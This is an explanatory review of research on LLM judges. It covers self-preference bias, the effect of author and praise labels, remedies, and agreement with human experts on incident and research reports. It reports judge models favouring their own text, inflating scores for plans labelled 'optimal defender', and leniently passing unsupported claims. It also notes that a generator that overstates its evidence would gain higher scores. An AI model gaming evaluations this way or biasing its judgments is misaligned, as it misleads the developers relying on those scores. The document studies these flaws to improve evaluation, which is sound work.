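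Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They had models judge news summaries and found that the models better at identifying their own summaries also favoured them more strongly (as recounted by Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*). This correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) also object in *Play Favorites* that the 2024 study compared a judge's scores for its own and other models' texts without an independent measure of quality, so some of the apparent bias may have reflected real differences in quality.

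Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed familiarity instead. They found that GPT-4 favoured its own text, and that judges gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity, according to the summary in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

If a model gives every token in a report a probability of 1 in 4, the report's perplexity for that model is 4, and at 1 in 10 it is 10. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for it, because it writes by choosing likely words. If judges prefer low-perplexity text, a judge could favour its own report without detecting who wrote it, and could also favour another model's report that used the same stock phrases.

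The cause of self-preference is still disputed, but more recent evidence tends to support the explanation that judges favour text they recognise as their own. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that self-preference correlated with a judge's ability to identify its own text and with the text's length, but much less with perplexity.

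### Separating bias from quality

Spiliopoulou and colleagues use human scores as the measure of quality and estimate what the judge adds for its own text. In simplified notation, their model is:

judge's score = leniency + *β* × human score + *γ* (if the judge wrote the text) + *λ* (if another model in its family wrote it) + criterion + error

The leniency term accounts for judges that give everyone high marks, and *β* measures how closely the judge follows the human scores. *γ* measures self-preference, and *λ* measures the bonus a judge gives to other models in its own family. The criterion term accounts for some criteria generally getting higher marks than others.

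In the researchers' illustration, *β* is 0.8, *γ* is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people score both texts at 0.5, the judge gives the other model's text 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. The bonus can also reverse a ranking. If people score the judge's own text at 0.3 and the other model's at 0.5, the judge gives its own text 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49 and the other 0.40.

Nine models each responded to 596 questions and summarisation tasks. Three trained people rated each of the 5,364 answers on six criteria, and the same nine models also judged the answers. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The biases were small, but so were the differences between good models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o might differ by only 0.02, about the size of the bias.

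For the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-preference was stronger on logical correctness, which includes factual accuracy, than on most other criteria. But most models showed less self-preference on summaries than on open questions. An incident report combines a summary with a diagnosis, so it is unclear which result applies to incident reports.

The method depends on the quality of the human scores. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The estimate of self-preference, *γ*, can also include other preferences. If a judge favors long texts more than people do and also writes long texts, *γ* includes some of its preference for length. In this dataset, adding a term for length hardly changed the estimates.

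### Replacing the judge's text with a substitute

A model that misread the logs when it wrote a report may misread them again as a judge. It might then accept a false cause in its own report, but it might also accept that cause in any other report. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that earlier studies counted many such mistakes as self-preference.

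They test for this in four steps:

1. Find questions where the judge's own answer is worse than a rival's.
2. Measure the probability that the judge votes for its own answer.
3. Replace that answer with one by another model that is also worse than the rival's, and measure again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

Any difference left over is self-preference, because the judge faced the same question and the same rival both times. Some of their results, in percentages and percentage points:

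| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for the substitute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21.4 | 25.2 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1 | 34.1 | +20.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0 | 42.7 | +19.3 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail news summaries | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |

On MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, the substitutes removed an average of 99% of measured self-preference, and only two of 11 judges still showed a statistically significant bias. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, seven of the 11 still did. Across all the tasks, the substitutes accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that would have been measured with the older method.

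The mathematics result is weaker than it looks because some judges had only 20 to 30 wrong answers to test, too few to detect a moderate bias. A substitute may also be much better or worse than the answer it replaces, even though both are worse than the rival's.

News summarisation is the closest of these tasks to incident reporting, and on it GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured the substitutes over their own summaries. But both judges are several generations old, and GPT-5, a model from the same developer, determined which summaries were worse.

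#### Equal-quality pairs and outside judges

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead used pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. For each of 20 other models, they measured how often it chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the largest positive bias, 74.1% − 43.4% = 30.7 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest negative bias, 19.3% − 42.2% = −22.9 points. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them.

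The weak point is the definition of equal quality. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrated Claude's answers, Claude was right to reject them.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* found a more uniform pattern, with all eight models favouring their own answers. The models answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the names hidden. The researchers measured bias by subtracting the rank a model gave its own answer from the average rank the other judges gave it. If the other judges ranked an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, the bias was 2. The average bias was 1.22 places. The two Claude models in the study were newer than the one Yang and colleagues tested.

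Writing well does not raise a model's score on this measure, because every judge ranks the same text. But when a judge disagrees with the others, the measure does not show which of them is right. *PRIMEAPE* compared judges' verdicts with human verdicts, and found self-preference in 9 of 12 pairings of a judge with a generator from its own family.

Many judge models seem to favour their own text, but the size and even the direction of the bias depend on the model, the task and the method of measurement, so no published figure is a safe basis for correcting win rates on incident reports.

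### Why a stronger judge can still be biased

A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes can still favour one side. This matters because many developers choose the strongest available model as the judge, expecting it to be fairer than the generators it assesses.

Models in the same family often share training data and methods, and a developer may train a small model on a large one's output. The small model's wording may then resemble that of a large judge from the same family, and the two may make the same factual errors. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the scores of two weaker Claude models. GPT judges also favoured other GPT models, while Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias.

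Using a judge from a different developer than the report generator doesn't guarantee independence. Li and colleagues (2025) found that judges can favour models trained on text that the judge itself generated. A GPT judge may therefore favour reports from another developer's model if that model was trained on GPT's output, just as it may favour reports that GPT wrote.

#### Objective criteria

Pombal and colleagues tested whether clear criteria solve the problem. Their judges gave a yes-or-no verdict on each requirement, for example whether a text avoided commas or a program passed a particular test. A computer could check every answer, so there was no room for differences of taste. The researchers calculated this ratio:

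self-preference ratio = rate at which the judge passes its own failures ÷ rate at which it passes unrelated models' failures

A judge that wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. On programming tasks, the ratios were:

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Self-preference ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 |
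| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and the most biased by this measure. This is partly because it rarely passed other models' failures, so passing its own at even a modest rate produced a large ratio. Its own failures may also have been harder to spot. Among programs of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15. On instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were slightly above 1.

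Among the models tested on those instructions in every format, self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparisons than when the judge scored each text alone or checked separate requirements. A judge may recognize its own text more easily when it sees both side by side. The researchers left GPT-5 and Claude out of that comparison to save money.

Self-preference can also shift final scores when the criteria leave more to opinion. On medical conversations, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after adjusting for its general leniency. Criteria about communication were more susceptible to this bias than criteria about accuracy.

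### What author labels do

Chae and colleagues designed an experiment in which wording could not reveal the author, because the models wrote no text of their own. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, repeated this 30 times, and then scored all the selections from 1 to 7.

Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others. Nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best, so the high marks it gave itself mostly reflected quality. After Chae and colleagues allowed for quality and leniency, and removed two judges that gave almost everything similar marks, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. They take this as evidence against familiarity as a cause of self-preference, but all the selections used the same sentences, so the experiment could not test whether judges prefer familiar wording.

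The researchers then told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, whichever model had made the selection. In a second experiment with full-length research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

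Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, found almost no overall effect in a cybersecurity study. Four models proposed defence plans against attacks such as ransomware, and the same four judged the plans on a six-point scale. The researchers put false author names on the plans and compared the scores with those for the anonymous versions. When a plan carried the judge's own name, the average score changed as follows:

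- ChatGPT: +0.33
- Claude: +0.11
- Gemini: −0.26
- Grok: −0.19

The average over all 108 scores was about zero, because the increases and decreases cancelled out. Since the names were always false, this result shows how a name affects the scores, not whether a judge favours a plan it actually wrote. The names may also have been a weaker signal than the words "your own", because the model had to recognise the name as its own.

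A label that praised the plan had a much larger effect. When the researchers labelled a deliberately poor plan "optimal defender", its average score rose from 1.76 without a label to 3.44. A generator that puts "verified root-cause analysis" at the top of its incident reports might gain in the same way, so removing the author's name is not enough.

### A difficult case: reports for peacebuilding

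*Towards Automated Situation Awareness* is the study closest to incident reporting. GPT-4o and LLaMA 3 wrote 60 reports on conflicts and social unrest in 13 countries, using news articles, conflict records and economic data. Three judge models and two experts from the United Nations Development Programme answered the same yes-or-no questions about them. According to the text of the study, the reports earned these shares of the possible points:

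| Assessor | GPT's reports | LLaMA's reports | GPT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93% | +7 points |
| LLaMA 3 | 82% | 78% | +4 points |
| Claude 2 | 95% | 98% | −3 points |
| Human experts | 62% | 64% | −2 points |

At first sight, GPT inflated the scores of its own reports. But in the direct choices described earlier, the experts preferred GPT's reports 76% of the time. If GPT and the experts use the scale in the same way, then:

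GPT's lead in its own scores = real lead + self-preference

GPT's self-preference is 9 points if its reports were really 2 points worse, as on the experts' checklist, and zero if they were really 7 points better. The direct choices suggest that GPT's reports were better, but they don't show by how many points, so the scores are compatible with a large bias or none.

The experts' two results may be compatible. The seven checklist questions cover relevance, repetition, completeness and range of topics, but not accuracy. In the direct comparison, the experts chose which report was more accurate, which was more complete and which they preferred overall. GPT's reports could have been more accurate, or just better written, without scoring higher on the checklist.

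The other judges disagreed about whether GPT's reports were better. LLaMA also rated GPT's reports above its own, which is evidence that GPT's were better. Claude, which had written none of the reports, favoured LLaMA's. Its preference matched the experts' checklist but not their direct choices.

The study's text presents 62% against 64%, and 76% against 24%, as results for GPT and LLaMA, but its table of expert results lists the same numbers for two prompts, both used with GPT. If the table is right, we can't tell from these figures whether the experts preferred GPT's reports to LLaMA's.

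The clearest finding is that the judges' scores were too high. Their averages ranged from 78% to 100%, while the experts' averages were between 60% and 64% under either reading of the table. GPT's perfect average, like the perfect accuracy score in *HARNESS*, could not separate better reports from worse ones. The researchers would need to publish the experts' and judges' scores for each report before others could measure self-preference with a model like the one in *Play Favorites*.

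### Comparing the remedies

#### Judges from another family

A cross-family judge comes from a different company's model family than the generators. It removes the most direct source of self-preference and costs no more than any other judge. If the generators run on GPT and Claude, the judge has to come from a third family, and the developer should check whether either generator was trained on the judge's output.

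An outside judge can still favor features that are more common in one generator's reports. It may also be less accurate than the judge it replaces, so the developer should test it on pairs where the better report is known.

#### Panels without the authors' families

A panel only helps if none of its members judges a report from its own model family. Suppose GPT, Claude and Gemini vote on a report by GPT and a report by Claude. If GPT and Claude each vote for their own report, Gemini decides every comparison. Using Gemini alone would give the same result for a third of the price. The judges' biases also won't cancel out if they differ in size or direction, as Yang and colleagues found.

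Pombal and colleagues formed a panel of judges from five model families, all of which had also written some of the texts. Voting reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Most of the benefit came from including accurate judges, and less from the variety of families. In *PRIMEAPE*, majority votes matched human verdicts no better than the best single judge did. A panel can also reduce random variation, which is a separate benefit from reducing self-preference.

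#### Paraphrasing

A third model can rewrite both reports to remove wording that the judge might recognise or find familiar. Mahbub and Feng proposed this in 2025 and tested it on reading-comprehension questions. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated that set-up with substitutes, only one of three judges showed any self-preference, so paraphrasing would have little to correct.

Paraphrasing also can't hide which facts a writer selected. In the experiment with story elements, the wording was identical, but a simple program still correctly identified which of the ten models had made a selection in 51% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. Incident-report generators probably also differ in which events they tend to put in the timeline.

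The greater risk is that paraphrasing changes the facts. If "the update may have caused the deletion" becomes "the update caused the deletion", the judge assesses an error that the generator did not make. The developer would have to check every rewritten report against the original, and even then the win rate would be based on text that no user receives.

#### Hidden authorship

Hiding the author's name takes almost no effort and prevents the label effects that Chae and colleagues measured. The developer should also remove model names from footers and file names, along with any claims about the report's quality. A report on an incident involving an AI agent must still name the agent's model, because that is part of the incident.

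Hiding names does not remove self-preference. All eight judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* favoured their own answers without seeing names, and revealing the names reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places.

#### Separate verdicts on each criterion

Yang and colleagues also asked strongly biased judges to choose the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) and used the majority choice as the verdict. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The method is a useful addition to a cross-family judge, but most of the bias remains if the judge is related to a generator.

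### Why agreement between families is not proof

A developer may have judges from two model families assess the same reports, as in the two-judge check in the *Insights Generator* study, and treat agreement as confirmation. If both judges are unrelated to the models that wrote the reports, agreement makes self-preference an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that the verdict is correct.

Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge picks the better report 70% of the time and can't call a tie. If their errors are independent, both are right in 49% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong in 9% (0.3 × 0.3). They agree in 58% of comparisons, and 84% of those shared verdicts are right (49 ÷ 58). If they always make the same mistakes, they agree in every comparison but are right in only 70%. More agreement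 can therefore mean that the second judge adds less information.

Judges from different families can make the same mistake because they all lack the logs, as with the false cause in Report B. They can also do so because they have learned much the same general advice. In one of Malacaria and Zhang's tests, four judges from four developers all favoured a plan for protecting shop payment systems that prioritised encrypting card data. Experts widely recommend that measure, but it was not the best way to block the attack paths in that scenario.

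Disagreement between judges is often more useful than agreement. Pombal and colleagues found that discarding criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference. A developer of incident reports should keep the disputed incidents, since they may be the hardest and most important, and can send them to an expert who has the logs. The expert should also check a sample of the incidents on which the judges agree, because otherwise nobody would find the mistakes the judges share.

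## How often the judge agrees with human experts

A judge model will disagree with an expert on some verdicts, as would a second expert. The number of disagreements therefore means little until the developer knows how often experts disagree among themselves. Most published figures concern research reports, which AI systems write by searching the web or a collection of papers and summarising what they find. Studies of incident reports have answered only parts of the question.

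### Agreement, kappa and rank correlation

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but can be high by chance. If an expert and a judge model each prefer generator X's report on 90% of incidents, they will agree on 82% of incidents even if their verdicts are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa removes that part:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

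An observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17 when chance agreement is 82%. The same 85% gives a kappa of 0.70 if each generator wins half the time, because chance agreement is then 50%.

Ties complicate both measures. When the expert calls a tie and the judge picks a winner, one study may count a full disagreement, another may count half a disagreement, and a third may drop the pair. Percentages from studies with different rules for ties are not comparable.

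Rank correlation ignores single verdicts and compares the order in which two raters place the generators. Kendall's tau, a common version, looks at every possible pair of generators:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 if the judge and the experts rank the generators identically, −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Three generators form only three pairs, so without ties tau can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1, and a perfect correlation is weak evidence of agreement.

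### The same win rate from different verdicts

A judge can rank generators correctly while being wrong about most of the individual incidents it was supposed to assess. Suppose experts and a judge model each compare reports by X and Y on 100 incidents, with no ties:

| | Judge prefers X | Judge prefers Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts prefer X | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Experts prefer Y | 24 | 16 | 40 |
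| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Suppose a judge and a panel of experts compare reports from systems X and Y on 100 incidents, and each prefers X's report in 60. They rank the systems the same way, but they may agree on only 52 incidents, 36 where both prefer X and 16 where both prefer Y. That is the agreement expected by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52), so kappa is zero. The experts might prefer X because it usually finds the right cause, and the judge because X usually writes more. In that case, the judge's win rate would become wrong if Y's developer made its reports longer.

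Most judges do better than this one. If their errors favour neither generator, the win rate can still be good enough to choose between the two, even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

### Experts as a benchmark

If two experts agree on 60% of pairs, a judge that agrees with experts on 60% of pairs does about as well as another expert would. The same 60% would be poor if the experts agreed with each other on 90%. Careful studies therefore report both how often the judge agrees with experts and how often experts agree with each other.

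A judge can, however, agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other, because each expert's verdicts include slips and personal tastes. Like the two judges in the earlier calculation, two experts who each independently pick the better report 70% of the time agree on only 58% of pairs. A judge that always picked the better report would agree with each expert on 70% of pairs.

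*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes unusual research ideas. An automated pipeline ran preliminary experiments on the ideas and wrote a report on each. To check their judge model, GPT-5.5, the researchers recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one pair of reports, with the methods hidden and the order random, and five people saw each pair. The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The judge also matched the majority of the five experts on 8 of the 10 pairs.

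Ten pairs are too few to show that the judge was better than a typical expert. The 95% interval for the judge's 68% is 54% to 80%, which includes the typical expert's 58%. A result of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 94%.

A judge can also agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, even if it only compares the reports' lengths. If each expert independently picks the longer report 70% of the time, a judge that always picks the longer one agrees with each expert 70% of the time, while two experts agree with each other 58% of the time.

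Experts can disagree about which report is better without being careless. An engineer may want to know what caused an outage, while a manager may want to know how it affected customers, so they can reasonably choose different reports. The raters in the *Insights Generator* study also agreed little with one another.

### Five experts on 200 sets of research reports

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this problem. It tested the judge in ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which AI systems answer computer science questions with long, cited reports. Five experts took part, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science and one in mathematics. For each of 200 questions, an expert read reports from three of six systems and ranked them gold, silver or bronze by personal preference, with ties allowed.

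Two experts compared the reports in every set of three, and each comparison took an expert 45 to 50 minutes. The work took roughly 320 hours and cost almost $10,000 at the average rate of $31 an hour. Each set gives three pairs of reports, so the study's 200 sets give 600 pairs.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each report separately on four measures, and the researchers treated the report with the higher average as the winner. If the averages differed by less than a set threshold, they called a tie. They chose the threshold so that ties were about as common as in the experts' judgments. A judge that compares both reports directly might do better or worse.

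Two experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs, and the judge agreed with the experts on 51.6%. These figures are low partly because a tie against a win counts as a full disagreement. Hwang and colleagues report that expert agreement rises to 82.9% when such pairs get half credit. But half credit could raise 55.0% to at most 77.5%, so they probably gave full credit. In that case, the experts picked opposite winners on about 17% of pairs, and most of their disagreements were over whether either report was better.

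On the pairs where the experts agreed with each other, the judge matched them 62.4% of the time. Disagreement among the experts therefore can't explain why the judge failed to match them on more than a third of these pairs.

#### Ranking the six systems

The final rankings are close but not the same:

| System | Experts' rank | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 1 | 1 |
| ScholarQA-CS2-SFT, a small fine-tuned model | 2 | 3 |
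| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

Six systems form 15 pairs. The experts and the judge put 11 of them in the same order and 4 in the opposite order, so tau is (11 − 4) ÷ 15, or 0.47. The study reports a similar correlation, 0.40, for its data as a whole, but only 0.25 for single sets of reports.

Three of the four reversals involve Elicit, one of the six systems. Without it, the reported correlation between the rankings rises from 0.40 to 0.70, and to 1.00 on the pairs where the experts agreed. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the way they prepared the reports contributed to this. They converted every report to a common format so that style would not reveal the system, which may have made Elicit's reports harder to read. A developer who reformats incident reports to hide who wrote them should check for the same effect.

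#### Similar systems

As in Zheng and colleagues' study of chat answers, agreement depends heavily on how far apart the systems are in quality. Hwang and colleagues recalculated both figures for smaller groups:

| Systems compared | Two experts agree | Judge and experts agree |
|---|---|---|
| Two of very different quality | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| Three of very different quality | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
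| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |

A researcher using the same judge and the same experts could have reported 84% or 43% agreement, depending on which two systems were compared. The judge's agreement with the experts exceeded the expert benchmark when one system was clearly better and fell well short of it when the two were close. Each figure probably rests on only about 40 pairs, which gives margins of error of 11 to 15 points, but the gap between the figures is 41 points.

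The last row matters most for a developer comparing successive versions of a generator, because the two best systems come from the same institute and are close in quality.

Using a stronger judge model hardly improved agreement with human experts. Hwang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and overall agreement stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%.

### Why published figures vary so much

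Hwang and colleagues also collected results from five other benchmarks of research reports that compare a judge with expert preferences: ResearchQA, OpenScholar, DeepResearch Bench, DeepResearch-ReportEval and DeepResearchGym. Next to their own figures, these give a wide range:

| Benchmark | Systems compared | Two experts agree | Judge and experts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% | 75% |
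| DeepResearch Bench | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepResearch-ReportEval | 4 | – | 61.1% |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% | 50% |
| DeepResearchGym | 7 | kappa 0.87 | kappa 0.72 |

The judges' agreement with experts ranges from 3 points above the expert benchmark to 18 points below it. The table can't show which judge is best, because the benchmarks differ in their systems, questions and treatment of ties. OpenScholar and ResearchQA got very different results even though each compared three systems.

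#### Tuning a judge on its own test

Some agreement figures also come from reports that the researchers used to improve the judge. For DeepResearch-ReportEval, introduced in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025), three experts scored 120 reports, and the researchers then adjusted the judge's prompts by hand until its scores came close to the experts' average. On those 120 reports, the judge's quality scores still differed from the experts' by an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 4. The difference would probably be larger on new reports.

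Fan and colleagues consider an error of 0.72 points small, but it is larger than the 0.61-point gap between the best and worst average scores for overall quality in their comparison of four commercial systems. Averaging over 100 reports per system removes much of the random error, so the ranking of the systems may still be right. But an error that large could easily reverse the order of two individual reports.

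#### High agreement with one reviewer

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement. Its judge, GPT-5.5, matched a human reviewer on 69 of 80 pairs, or 86.25% (95% interval 77.5% to 93.75%). Kappa was 0.746, which implies agreement by chance on about 46% of pairs. The judge worked through a long list of criteria for each task, located the relevant passages and checked some claims against outside sources.

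A much simpler judge, GPT-5.5 reading both reports and choosing one, agreed with the reviewer on 83.75% of the 80 pairs, two pairs fewer than the full procedure. Eighty pairs are too few to tell whether that difference is real, but enough to show that both methods did far better than chance. Developers of incident-report generators use direct choice between two reports more than any other method, so the simpler judge is the closest match to what they do.

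The reviewer called seven pairs ties, and the full procedure picked a winner in all seven. On the 73 pairs where the reviewer had a preference, the procedure picked the opposite winner only four times, so agreement was 95%. A judge like this is good at finding the better report when there is one, but it will also pick a winner when the two reports are equally good.

Agreement on single criteria was lower:

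- reasoning: 78.75%;
- synthesis of the findings: 72.5%;
- readability: 67.5%;
- meeting the requirements of the task: 65%;
- evidence: 58.75%.

Agreement is lowest on evidence and on meeting the task's requirements, the two criteria closest to accuracy and comprehensiveness. Overall agreement can therefore be 86% even when agreement is much weaker on the properties a developer wants to measure.

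One member of the project team supplied all 80 verdicts, so there is no way to tell whether 86% agreement is above or below what two people would reach with each other. The sample included pairs with small, medium and large gaps in the judge's scores, and the pairs with large gaps probably raised the agreement rate.

Wu and colleagues set a harder task in a separate experiment with edited reports. Human reviewers confirmed whether each edited report was better than, worse than or equal to the original. With a DeepSeek model as the judge, the full procedure recognised 32 of 40 improvements but only 19 of 40 deteriorations, even though the researchers had chosen the threshold for a tie to suit these reports. Developers face the same task when they check whether a new version of their system writes worse reports.

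### What specialist knowledge changes

Overall preference is a poor test of whether the judge assesses a particular criterion correctly. Hwang and colleagues showed this by asking experts both for a preference and for separate ratings on the judge's four measures:

- answer recall: whether the report covers what the answer needs, which is close to comprehensiveness;
- answer relevance: how much of the report addresses the question;
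- citation precision: how many citations support the claims they are attached to;
- citation recall: how many claims have full support from their citations.

They ran this test in two versions. Near-experts chose existing questions within or close to their field, which gave 60 pairs from 20 questions. Deep experts wrote their own questions on topics they knew intimately, which gave 75 pairs from 25 questions. With the extra ratings, each set of three reports took 90 minutes. The table gives the share of pairs on which the judge's score pointed the same way as the experts' verdict:

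| Judge's score | Near-experts' preference | Near-experts' rating of the same measure | Deep experts' preference | Deep experts' rating of the same measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of all four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

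The judge's coverage scores matched the experts' overall preferences on only a quarter of pairs, but matched the experts' own coverage ratings on about 60%. The first figure is probably low because these experts often preferred a report for other reasons, not because the judge can't assess coverage. Some put most weight on relevance and coverage, and others on citations. To check the judge's coverage scores, a developer needs to compare them with experts' ratings of coverage rather than their overall preferences.

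On overall preference, the judge agreed with deep experts 57.3% of the time and with near-experts 65.0% of the time. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge can stand in for a general researcher but not for a specialist. However, with so few pairs, the margin of error on the 7.7-point difference is about 16 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The questions also differed between the two groups. The researchers had replaced Elicit with another system for the deep experts, but this should have raised agreement, if anything.

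A follow-up supports this. The experts reviewed 151 passages whose relevance they and the judge had assessed differently, and saw the judge's reasons where it had given any. Near-experts and deep experts insisted on their own answer about equally often, in 15% to 17% of cases. Near-experts were more willing to adopt the judge's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference a matter of opinion. Similarly, an engineer who did not work on an incident may accept a confident explanation that the engineer who fixed it would not.

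#### Errors that only specialists notice

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, tested two fields in which a false statement can do harm. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each chose between two model-written answers to 25 questions from their field. GPT-4 judged the same answers. These are short pieces of advice, and stronger models have long since replaced GPT-4, so the percentages are history:

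| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts agree | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, and experts agree | 68% | 64% |
| Two experts agree | 75% | 72% |

Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised agreement by 4 points in each field, which is one question out of 25. The study also reports agreement on accuracy, clarity and three other aspects. Each of these figures is based on about ten questions, so 80% agreement means about eight of them. Ten questions are too few to rank the aspects.

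The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. Experts rejected answers for misleading claims about nutrients or for suggesting a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked these faults and praised the answer for following the instructions. It also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted shorter answers that a patient could follow.

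A newer judge shows the same leniency. Hwang and colleagues had 15 AI researchers check 80 claims from the computer science reports against the cited passages. The judge and the researchers agreed on whether a claim had full support 69% of the time. In 85% of their disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. Because most of the errors are in this direction, a generator that overstates its evidence would score higher than it should.

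#### Giving the judge an expert's checklist

Experts can also write down what to look for before the judge starts. *DEER* measured the effect on 45 research reports. Two experts in each report's subject rated it independently, and five judge models scored it under four sets of instructions. From the scores, the researchers worked out how often judge and experts would prefer the same report:

| Instructions to the judge | Pairwise agreement with experts | Correlation of scores |
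|---|---|---|
| Rate the overall quality | 68% | 0.63 |
| Rate several broad dimensions | 77% | 0.66 |
| Rate 101 detailed items | 76% | 0.64 |
| The same items, plus an expert's guidance on the task | 84% | 0.73 |
| Two experts, for comparison | 79% | 0.81 |

The guidance lists what an adequate report on that task must contain. One expert drafts it and a second from the same field reviews it. Telling the judge what a specialist would expect improved the results and made the judges more consistent with each other. Splitting the criteria into 101 items brought no improvement.

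With the guidance, the judges scored above the expert benchmark on comparisons of pairs but below it on the correlation of scores. We can't tell from the same 45 reports which result to believe, and the study is better evidence that guidance helps than that judges surpass experts. For incident reports, the guidance would have to name the real cause and the essential facts. An expert can write it after a thorough investigation, but not while the cause is still unknown.

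### What studies of incident reports have measured

The nearest equivalent for security incidents is a checklist based on what practitioners look for in a report. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) describe MESSALA, a judge for reports from security operations centres, the teams that investigate alerts about possible attacks. They studied 13 public guidelines and interviewed 15 practitioners from eight organisations about what makes a report good.

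The practitioners' criteria are more specific than "accurate and comprehensive". They wanted a report to start with whether the alert was genuine and how urgent it was, then list the next steps in order of priority. They also wanted it to explain what the affected machines are for, because the same network traffic can be routine on one machine and alarming on another. Finally, they wanted it to compare the event with past behaviour and link each conclusion to evidence that a third party could check. One practitioner complained that reports "often just list IP addresses that communicated".

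One of the criteria conflicts with comprehensiveness. According to the practitioners, a good report states what the team examined, where its analysis stopped and who should take over, rather than trying to cover everything. An expert may therefore prefer the report that a judge marks down as incomplete.

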